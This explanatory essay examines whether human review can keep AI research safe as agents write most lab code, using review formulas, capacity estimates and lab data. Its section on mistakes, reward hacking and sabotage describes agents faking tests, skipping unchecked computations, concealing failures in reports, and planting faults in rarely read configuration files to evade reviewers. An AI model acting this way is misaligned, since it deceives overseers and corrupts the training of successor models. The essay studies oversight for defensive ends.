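# Can human review keep AI research safe as AI does more of the work?

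## What human review of AI work is and what it would have to do

In AI development, human review means that a person examines work an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it. It is one form of oversight, which means knowing what AI systems do and being able to correct or stop them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and gives reviewing AI output for errors as an example of such control.

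Human review of AI work has become more important because the companies that build the leading AI models now hand much of their own research and development to those models, including most of the coding. This is called AI research automation. People are still responsible for the results. Whether they can check them well enough to keep the research safe depends on practical matters such as how much there is to read and how often reviewers notice problems.

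### One change to training code

Each time the AI company Anthropic releases a new version of its model Claude, it runs the same test. Staff give Claude a working program that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the program as fast as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude works here as an agent, an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor.

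Suppose the same thing happens in ordinary work. An engineer asks an agent to speed up the code that will train the company's next model. The agent edits the code, runs a short experiment and writes a page reporting that training takes a third less time with no loss of quality. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into that code. The engineer reads the page, looks over the change and approves it.

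A person could have checked this work at five points, starting with the plan. A plan is short, and a bad idea is easiest to correct before anyone has acted on it. But the agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Based on a similar finding that people trust plausible plans too readily, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends putting the human check on the step that nobody can undo.

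The code shows what the agent changed. By the time the engineer opens it, other checks have usually run. Some are mechanical checks, such as tests, type checkers or proof checkers, which apply fixed rules. Another may be an automated reviewer, an AI model that reads other work and flags or blocks faults. At Anthropic, one reads every proposed change before it can merge. Engineers can be tempted to trust these checks too much. The developers Mitchell and colleagues describe tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

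The reviewer also has to check whether the experiment compared the old and new code fairly. This means checking that both used the same training data and that the measure of quality could detect the kind of damage a faster method might do. Reading the code is not enough to establish this, and sometimes the only way to find out is to run the experiment again.

A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a task. Reviewers can check the agent's report against it and see, for example, whether the agent tried twelve versions and reported only the luckiest. This check matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, such reports can conceal failures. They add that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so a reviewer does better to rely on the logged commands and their outputs than on the commentary between them. But transcripts are long,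 and an approval process can easily leave them out.

The last step is the release decision, when someone judges whether the model trained with the new code is fit for use. That person sees test scores and summaries and relies on everyone who checked the work earlier. By then, flaws are expensive to fix. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that removing a flaw from a trained model means training it again, and that the flaw may not be detectable at all. They also observe that labs use new models internally before releasing them to the public, so a check done only at public release comes after the model is already in use.

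### In, on and over the loop

The engineer who approves the pull request is "in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. Two related phrases have since come into use for other positions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list the three positions and how each tends to fail. The table below follows them except in its third column.

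| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each step or output | The work stops | Approval becomes a rubber stamp when volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches, and steps in on exceptions | The work goes ahead | Attention decays; alerts pile up |
| Over the loop | Sets goals and reviews totals | The work goes ahead towards the goals set | Drift and individual harms come to light late |

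The third column uses a test from Baum and Laux (2026), *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person in the loop a gate, because no output can take effect without that person's contribution, and a person on the loop a switch, because the process runs unless the person intervenes. A small design change can turn one into the other. A human who must approve an action before the computer takes it is a gate, but a human who only has a limited time to object before the computer acts is a switch, even though the two screens might look almost alike.

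A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate on this definition even if it has become routine. Baum and Laux are describing where a person stands in the chain of causes, and they ask separately whether the person has the capacity, information and authority to do any good there. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". An engineer who approves the pull request unread is therefore fully in the loop but does nothing to make the code safer. This can result from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong, or from approval fatigue, which is the decline of scrutiny in someone who has to approve things repeatedly.

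Approving every step can also take more time than people have. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small system that uses an agent to improve a language model's training code overnight. According to turab45, in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, keeps the change if the model's score improved and otherwise reverts it, and repeats this about a hundred times by morning. A person in the loop would have to make a decision every five minutes all night. Karpathy's user instead oversees the loop, choosing the score beforehand and looking at the accumulated results in the morning.

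Most real arrangements mix the positions. Human approval appears in 36 percent of the agent set-ups in the public collection that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines, mostly for actions that are destructive, affect live systems or money, or reach the outside world. The mix also shifts as trust grows. Among Anthropic's internal users of its coding agent, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction or because they were paying less attention, and a count of interventions cannot show which.

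### Two earlier warnings

Long before language models, engineers knew that capable machines are hard to supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated whatever they could and left the human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that skill and knowledge fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when something unusual goes wrong. Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called supervising the computer's decisions an impossible task, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors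 than the operator can. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether they look acceptable.

She did think detailed checking could be made possible by having the computer make decisions using methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Few designers have done this. A review some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the same ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

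Mitchell and colleagues hold that her argument applies to AI agents. The half-hour limit, however, matters far more for someone watching an agent live than for someone reviewing finished code, because a pull request doesn't change while a person reads it. The problem of the meta-level affects both, since a reviewer who could not have found the faster training method unaided may only be able to judge whether it looks reasonable.

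The other warning came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) demands that no AI system be able to replicate or improve itself, including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

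In Baum and Laux's terms, the signatories asked for a gate. They did not say how small a step counts as improvement or what the approver has to know. On a literal reading, the engineer's click on a pull request that speeds up the training of the next model is explicit human approval, even if the engineer didn't understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless. To make the demand meaningful, they propose comprehension audits, which are oral exams where staff show independent auditors, without AI help, that they understand work they accepted.

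### The chance that review stops a failure

For review to stop a failure, someone has to look at the faulty work, notice the fault, and get it corrected before it does damage. The chance of all this is a product:

**chance that a failure is stopped = coverage × detection rate × chance that the finding is acted on in time**

Coverage is the share of AI-made work that gets any review, and the detection rate is the share of real errors in reviewed work that the reviewer finds. In an invented example, people review 80 percent of changes, find 30 percent of the errors in what they review, and act in time on 90 percent of what they find. Out of 100 faulty changes, they review 80, notice the fault in 24 and stop about 22 (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22). The other 78 or so go through, even though the company can truthfully report that people review 80 percent of its changes.

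Because the terms multiply, the smallest one limits the result most. In this example, raising coverage to 100 percent lifts the result only to 0.27, whereas doubling the detection rate lifts it to 0.43. The formula also assumes that faults are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed work. It therefore underestimates how well review works at a lab that directs reviewers to risky changes, and overestimates it at a lab whose worst faults are in files that nobody opens.

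The need to act in time is easy to overlook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and a problem found in monitoring can go uncorrected if any later step fails. The engineer may notice an odd number, doubt that it matters, and mention it only after the large training run has begun. How soon someone has to act depends on the work. Baum and Laux set the deadline at the moment an output takes effect, however many hours or days away that is. In Karpathy's overnight loop, the deadline is minutes away, because each change the agent keeps becomes the basis for the next.

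Several points of review ought to help, but they are seldom independent. If five checks were independent and each had a 22 percent chance of stopping a failure, together they would stop about 70 percent of failures. In practice, an engineer who has read the agent's confident summary will be influenced by it when reading the code and the result. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgement separately from the system and people whose judgement partly consists of what the system shows them, and note that a human's value as an independent check often depends on this difference.

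The formula gives a proportion, so the number of failures that get through also depends on the amount of work. If there are ten times as many changes, with the same rate of faults and the same quality of review, ten times as many faults get through. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people achieve, and they do not assume that automation must widen it. Agents produce more work to check and may leave fewer people who know the code. But they also leave fuller records than human colleagues do, free researchers' time for checking, and may come to make fewer errors than people.

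### Mistakes, work shaped for its judge, and sabotage

A detection rate is specific to a kind of fault, and reviewers of AI research have to catch faults with different origins. Many are honest mistakes, which human researchers have always made too. The agent in the example might misunderstand the request, or test the old and new code on different data.

Other faults come from reward hacking, in which an agent shapes its work to look good to whoever or whatever judges it. The agent might gain its speed by skipping a computation that none of the correctness checks cover. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete implementations and faked tests among the known forms. An agent can do this without any hostile aim if its training or instructions reward passing the check.

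Deliberate harm is a separate problem, in which the model pursues an aim its developers did not intend and hides this. For example, it might sabotage an experiment or plant a weakness in the code that prepares the next model's training data.

A good record of catching honest mistakes is weak evidence that reviewers would catch sabotage. Honest mistakes occur regardless of where reviewers look, and they often cause a crash or an absurd number that exposes them. Faults from reward hacking are already harder to catch, because the ones that survive are those the judge tends to miss. A saboteur can deliberately place a fault where reviewers are unlikely to find it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers find 55 percent of the faults in the main training code and 5 percent of those in rarely read configuration files, and that mistakes are equally common in both. Their measured detection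 rate would therefore be 30 percent. If a model plants its fault in a configuration file, reviewers have only a 5 percent chance of finding it, and with coverage and timely action as before, the chance of stopping it falls from 22 percent to about 4. A model could exploit coverage and timing in the same way if it can predict which changes people will read and when.

Reviewers who miss ordinary bugs are unlikely to find deliberately hidden faults, but catching ordinary bugs is weaker evidence that they would find hidden ones. A lab can protect its coverage by choosing what to review at random, so that a model can't predict which work will be checked. There is no similar remedy for the detection rate, and ordinary experience does little to measure it, because reviewers can learn from the mistakes that turn up every week but not from sabotage that goes undetected.

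## How much research work AI now does inside the labs

The number of faults that get past human review depends on the reviewers and on the amount of work, which has grown fast since early 2025. Almost all the public figures come from the AI companies themselves, which count different things and often use their own models to count.

### Code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into production. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its method of tracing lines to Claude has gaps and because ordinary programs generate some of the remaining lines.

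Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, report similar shares. Bodkin and colleagues put the figure at 75 percent or more of new code for all three companies, citing Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic's figure varies by about ten percentage points depending on whether experimental code is counted, so these shares are too rough to rank the companies.

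The total amount of code matters more to a reviewer than AI's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had hardly changed. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had given one reason in October 2025: AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value.

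Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit if each piece of code also requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. An engineer who used to spend half the day on that other work could at most double their output, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work also got faster, or that engineers now produce much more code for each idea. Reviewing is part of the other work, and engineers can speed it up by reading less of the code.

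These objections are about productivity. The line count is a better measure of how much there is to review, because anyone who means to read everything has to read the low-value code too.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Outsiders have reason to discount such answers further. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey, on how employees used its models, and found that it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

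Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and review Claude's instead once it is as good as theirs. It predicts that if they cannot keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Later in the same document, the company reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not limit the overall pace. A lab in that position can accept the slower pace, have AI do the reviewing, or let people review less carefully.

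### Tasks that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers research as a whole rather than just code. It measures how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people and systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

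The terms come from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI leads, and AL5, where it needs no human. Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition under which AI leads when it carries out most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves what it produces. They point out that none of this requires the human to understand the work. If the engineer asks for faster training code, reads the agent's one-page report and approves the change, the task would probably be rated AL4. The rating would be the same for a colleague who spent two days checking the experiment.

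The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the tree's finest level. Claude then investigated how staff do each type of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of AI contribution.

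Claude therefore did much of the rating of its own role, which could bias the result in either direction. The written record has biases too, since Slack doesn't capture the thinking a researcher does on a walk. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may be more reliable than the level, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. But a scale with steps can make gradual change look sudden. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it. Regrading by outsiders would help. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations who would monitor such figures, and according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), it will publish the figures regularly.

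People still mostly decide what to work on. In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

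The company also tested its models' judgement within a project. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Good researchers' judgement was therefore still valuable in the spring of 2026, but the first result suggests that a model could often have warned a researcher who was going wrong.

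Outside the labs the split is similar. An Anthropic study of Claude Code sessions across occupations found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. This complicates review, because many of the faults that matter in research, such as an unfair comparison between two versions, lie in how the work was done. Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers also found that they were succeeding with AI at tasks outside their normal expertise. People doing such tasks are likely to review the results less well than specialists would.

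### Agent labour and human steering at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the August ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents that other agents start. An agent may get a lot done in an hour or spend it waiting for a program to finish, so 3.1 agent-workdays do not equal three extra researchers.

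Use of agents also varies widely around that average. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI found that in June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of users across the whole company each regularly had agents working for a combined 60-plus hours a day, many of them in parallel. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing one such user's agents would have less than eight minutes for each hour of their work.

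Agents still needed help with longer tasks. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those it could not judge. The result is decent evidence that researchers were still steering the longer jobs, but weaker evidence about review, because tasks with an unclear outcome are the ones that most need a careful reader. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest either company has come to publishing a measure of staff understanding, but they note that it does not show whether a researcher understood the code or just saw a bad result and asked for another attempt.

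OpenAI describes the role people still play much as Anthropic does. It says people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning. A decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did much of it.

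Researchers have also begun asking agents for help they used to seek from each other. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI describes this as removing a bottleneck, and it probably does. But in those conversations a second person also looked at the work, even though no one had scheduled a review.

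### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More code and agent-hours do not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. METR tried to measure progress directly, with unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on this for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

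METR's best estimate, published on 5 November, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data, as the table shows.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
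|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively credits about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR considers the 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

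The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because a benchmark needs clear answers, and much research has none. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its top-level conclusions freely and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing.

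Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, yet Anthropic had named human code review as a bottleneck only months before. Both can be true if review slows the work only a little, if AI now does more of the reviewing, or if people review less. The analysis of bottlenecks might have shown which explanation is right, but Anthropic redacted it (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

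Outside access also showed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

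Earlier forecasts were lower still. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would need to be roughly ten times larger than those it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that about a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's view better, although it covers all the ways AI speeds up progress, while the spring argument was only about staff productivity.

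METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A safeguard that depends on people noticing such a threshold in time has to allow for the possibility that they notice months late.

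### Whether staff still read the work

The figures so far measure how much AI produces and how often people step in, but they don't show much about whether anyone reads the output. The public evidence on that is mainly statements by staff, several of which Bodkin and colleagues collect. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people are losing both the ability and the will to take real responsibility for model-driven research. He said that colleagues throughout the organisation increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on, and that he himself barely looks at raw code any more.

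Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that when the company's model, Astra, produces something, people have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read or use it. According to roon, people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

At Anthropic, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a ladder called "Steps of AI Adoption" and places the company on step 3, "pushing toward 4". On step 3, the development process is automated and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something flags a problem. The safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents. On step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people state what they want and watch for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither step includes a check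 that a human understands the work.

Cherny's description is hard to reconcile with the definition behind the 26 percent. Under that definition, a human is supposed to approve the output when AI leads, and is therefore in the loop, whereas people who manage by exception are only on the loop. Practice may differ between teams, or people may approve large batches of work whose individual parts nobody has opened.

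This is testimony, so it cannot establish how common the practice is. Bodkin and colleagues are arguing for audits of human understanding and had reason to choose striking examples. Cherny built a coding product and has an interest in presenting its heavy use as the way forward. Selsam's remarks are more credible in one respect, because they are unflattering to both him and his employer. Anthropic published a comment from an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Together, the statements make it hard to assume that a typical change at these companies gets a close human reading, but they do not show whether the unread changes are trivial.

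### How much of the output matters for safety

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors) without human oversight. To judge whether a lab is doing this, an outsider would want to know who checks the work that shapes those successors, and figures on how much work AI does are a poor guide to that.

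Some of the work AI does inside the labs has little bearing on whether AI research stays safe. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Most of those fixes could contain a mistake without affecting how the next model behaves. Changing one line in the code that selects training data might affect the model's behavior a great deal, but it would add only one line to a count of merged code. Code that is never merged can also matter. A throwaway script may produce the result that persuades a team to change its training method, but the 80 percent figure covers only merged code, and a review at merging would not catch the script's errors.

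OpenAI sorts its agents' output by phase of research, such as building, running and analysing, and Anthropic sorts tasks by type. Both schemes can put a harmless change and a dangerous one in the same group.

The missing figure is the share of code that could affect how a model is trained, tested or monitored, and it could decide whether human reading is feasible. Suppose the share is a tenth. An Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so that tenth would be 0.8 times the engineer's entire 2024 output, and people could plausibly read all of it with care. If the share were half, it would be four times the 2024 output. Someone also has to sort the code first, and a model trying to hide a fault would have good reason to put it in the part labelled harmless.

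## How many people it would take to read the output

A lab that wants people to read its AI-made code, or just the part that matters for safety, can estimate how many readers it needs:

**reviewers needed = lines per day ÷ (lines read per hour × hours of close reading per day)**

Suppose a group of engineers and their agents change 10,000 lines of code a day. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour and can read closely for five hours a day gets through 1,500 lines, so the group needs about 7 reviewers. If the group's output rises eightfold, as output per engineer at Anthropic has since 2024, it needs about 53 reviewers.

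The pace of 300 lines an hour is an assumption. It leaves twelve seconds for each line, including the time to look up how the rest of the program uses it. At 150 lines an hour the larger volume takes 107 reviewers, and at 1,000 lines an hour it takes 16. Reviewers can read a list of settings faster than a new training method, so a lab would have to measure the pace on its own code.

Engineers can share the work of the 53 full-time readers. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024, or roughly 100 per working day. At that rate, about 100 developers would produce 10,000 lines a day, and they could read all of each other's code in 20 minutes a day each. After an eightfold rise in output, each would need two hours and 40 minutes. That is a large part of the day, but agents have also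 taken over most of the work of writing the code. If Anthropic's engineers each wrote more than 100 lines a day before the rise, the reading time would be proportionally longer.

Reading everything the agents write, including what nobody merges, would take far longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the company's employees would need to read a week of their agents' output. The estimates, which *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) goes through by department, are 12 hours for marketing staff, 26 for legal and policy staff, and 424 for engineering and research staff, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. If full-time readers each did five hours of close reading a day, five days a week, every engineer would need 17 of them.

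*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and covers only sessions that employees ran interactively. That speed suits ordinary prose, so code would take longer. But the output also includes drafts and dead ends that a reviewer of the finished change could skip. So a lab might have people read all the code it merges, but they could read full transcripts for only a small sample of tasks.

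### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Seven reviewers can keep up with 10,000 lines a day only if the lines arrive at a steady pace. Several large changes may come in one morning and none the next. A reviewer with nothing to read on Tuesday cannot save those hours for Wednesday, so clearing the backlog from a busy day takes spare capacity, and a team has less of it the closer it works to its limit.

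The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times also vary at random, and that one reviewer takes the changes in order. The average time from submission to decision is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), with both measured in changes per day. For a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait, including the review | Changes waiting or under review |
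|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

If arrivals rise from 9 to 9.9 changes a day, the work increases by a tenth but the wait becomes ten times as long. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the queue never reaches a stable length. At 11, it grows by about one change a day as long as the reviewer keeps the same pace.

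Few reviewers will keep to a careful pace, because working slightly faster shortens the wait so much. If the reviewer who faces 9.9 changes a day works 10 percent faster, the average wait drops from ten days to less than one. Working twice as fast cuts it to about a tenth of a day. A little skimming can therefore clear a large backlog, and a manager who watches only the waiting times will see an improvement.

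Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents' sessions at Anthropic already spend 80 percent of their elapsed time waiting for human input. This doesn't directly measure a review backlog, since an agent may be waiting for an answer to a question or for someone to come back to their desk. But the waiting puts people under pressure to respond quickly, and they struggle to tell which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children, where the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one who is bleeding. This makes it hard for a reviewer to put the most dangerous change first.

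### What reviewers did when the volume rose

When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, either the queue lengthens or people review less. The most detailed public evidence on which of these happens comes from the open-source study by Bodkin and colleagues. They collected pull requests from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included all public projects from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 larger organisations such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter's data include between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

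Over that time, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. By the end, 17 percent of pull requests contained traces of AI use, such as the signatures that some coding agents leave. The true share of pull requests made with AI is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The researchers separately examined 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

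| | First quarter of 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of merged pull requests with a human review** | | |
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| **Human comments per thousand lines reviewed** | | |
| No detected AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

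For changes without detected AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80 percent. But the share of merged pull requests from high-volume accounts grew from 5 to 15 percent, and few of those pull requests got a review. Across all three groups, the share with a human review fell from about 76 to 68 percent, judging by the monthly counts.

Three details make this decline less alarming. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed about 44 percent of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop to 20 percent comes from projects that joined the data later. The gap between AI and other changes also disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests. And they classified accounts as high-volume by output alone, so the low review rate for those accounts may have little to do with AI.

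A pull request counts as reviewed if one person other than the author has submitted a formal review, even if that person read none of it. The researchers therefore used comments as a rough measure of attention. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, but their monthly figures show that this was mostly because changes got larger. Among changes without detected AI use, the average reviewed pull request grew by nearly two-thirds, from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10.

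However, the number of comments is a poor measure of attention. Someone can read a change closely and find nothing to object to, or comment on a variable name without understanding the rest. The comment count leaves out any summary a reviewer writes at the end, and the line count includes files that ordinary programs generated. An automated reviewer may also have pointed out the obvious problems first. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive, which seems right. It is better evidence that written human feedback failed to keep pace with the code than that people stopped reading.

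*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on commercial software from the company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose more than fivefold, and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31 percent. Osmani, a software engineer, thinks merging unread code became normal because reviewers could not keep up, without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. He warns that Faros sells products in this market. Unreviewed merges could also still be rare after a 31 percent rise if they were rare before.

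Osmani also reports that only 16 percent of Anthropic's pull requests received a substantive review before the company introduced its automated code reviewer. If most of the others were approved after a glance, a lab that stopped having people read most changes closely would lose less than its formal process suggests.

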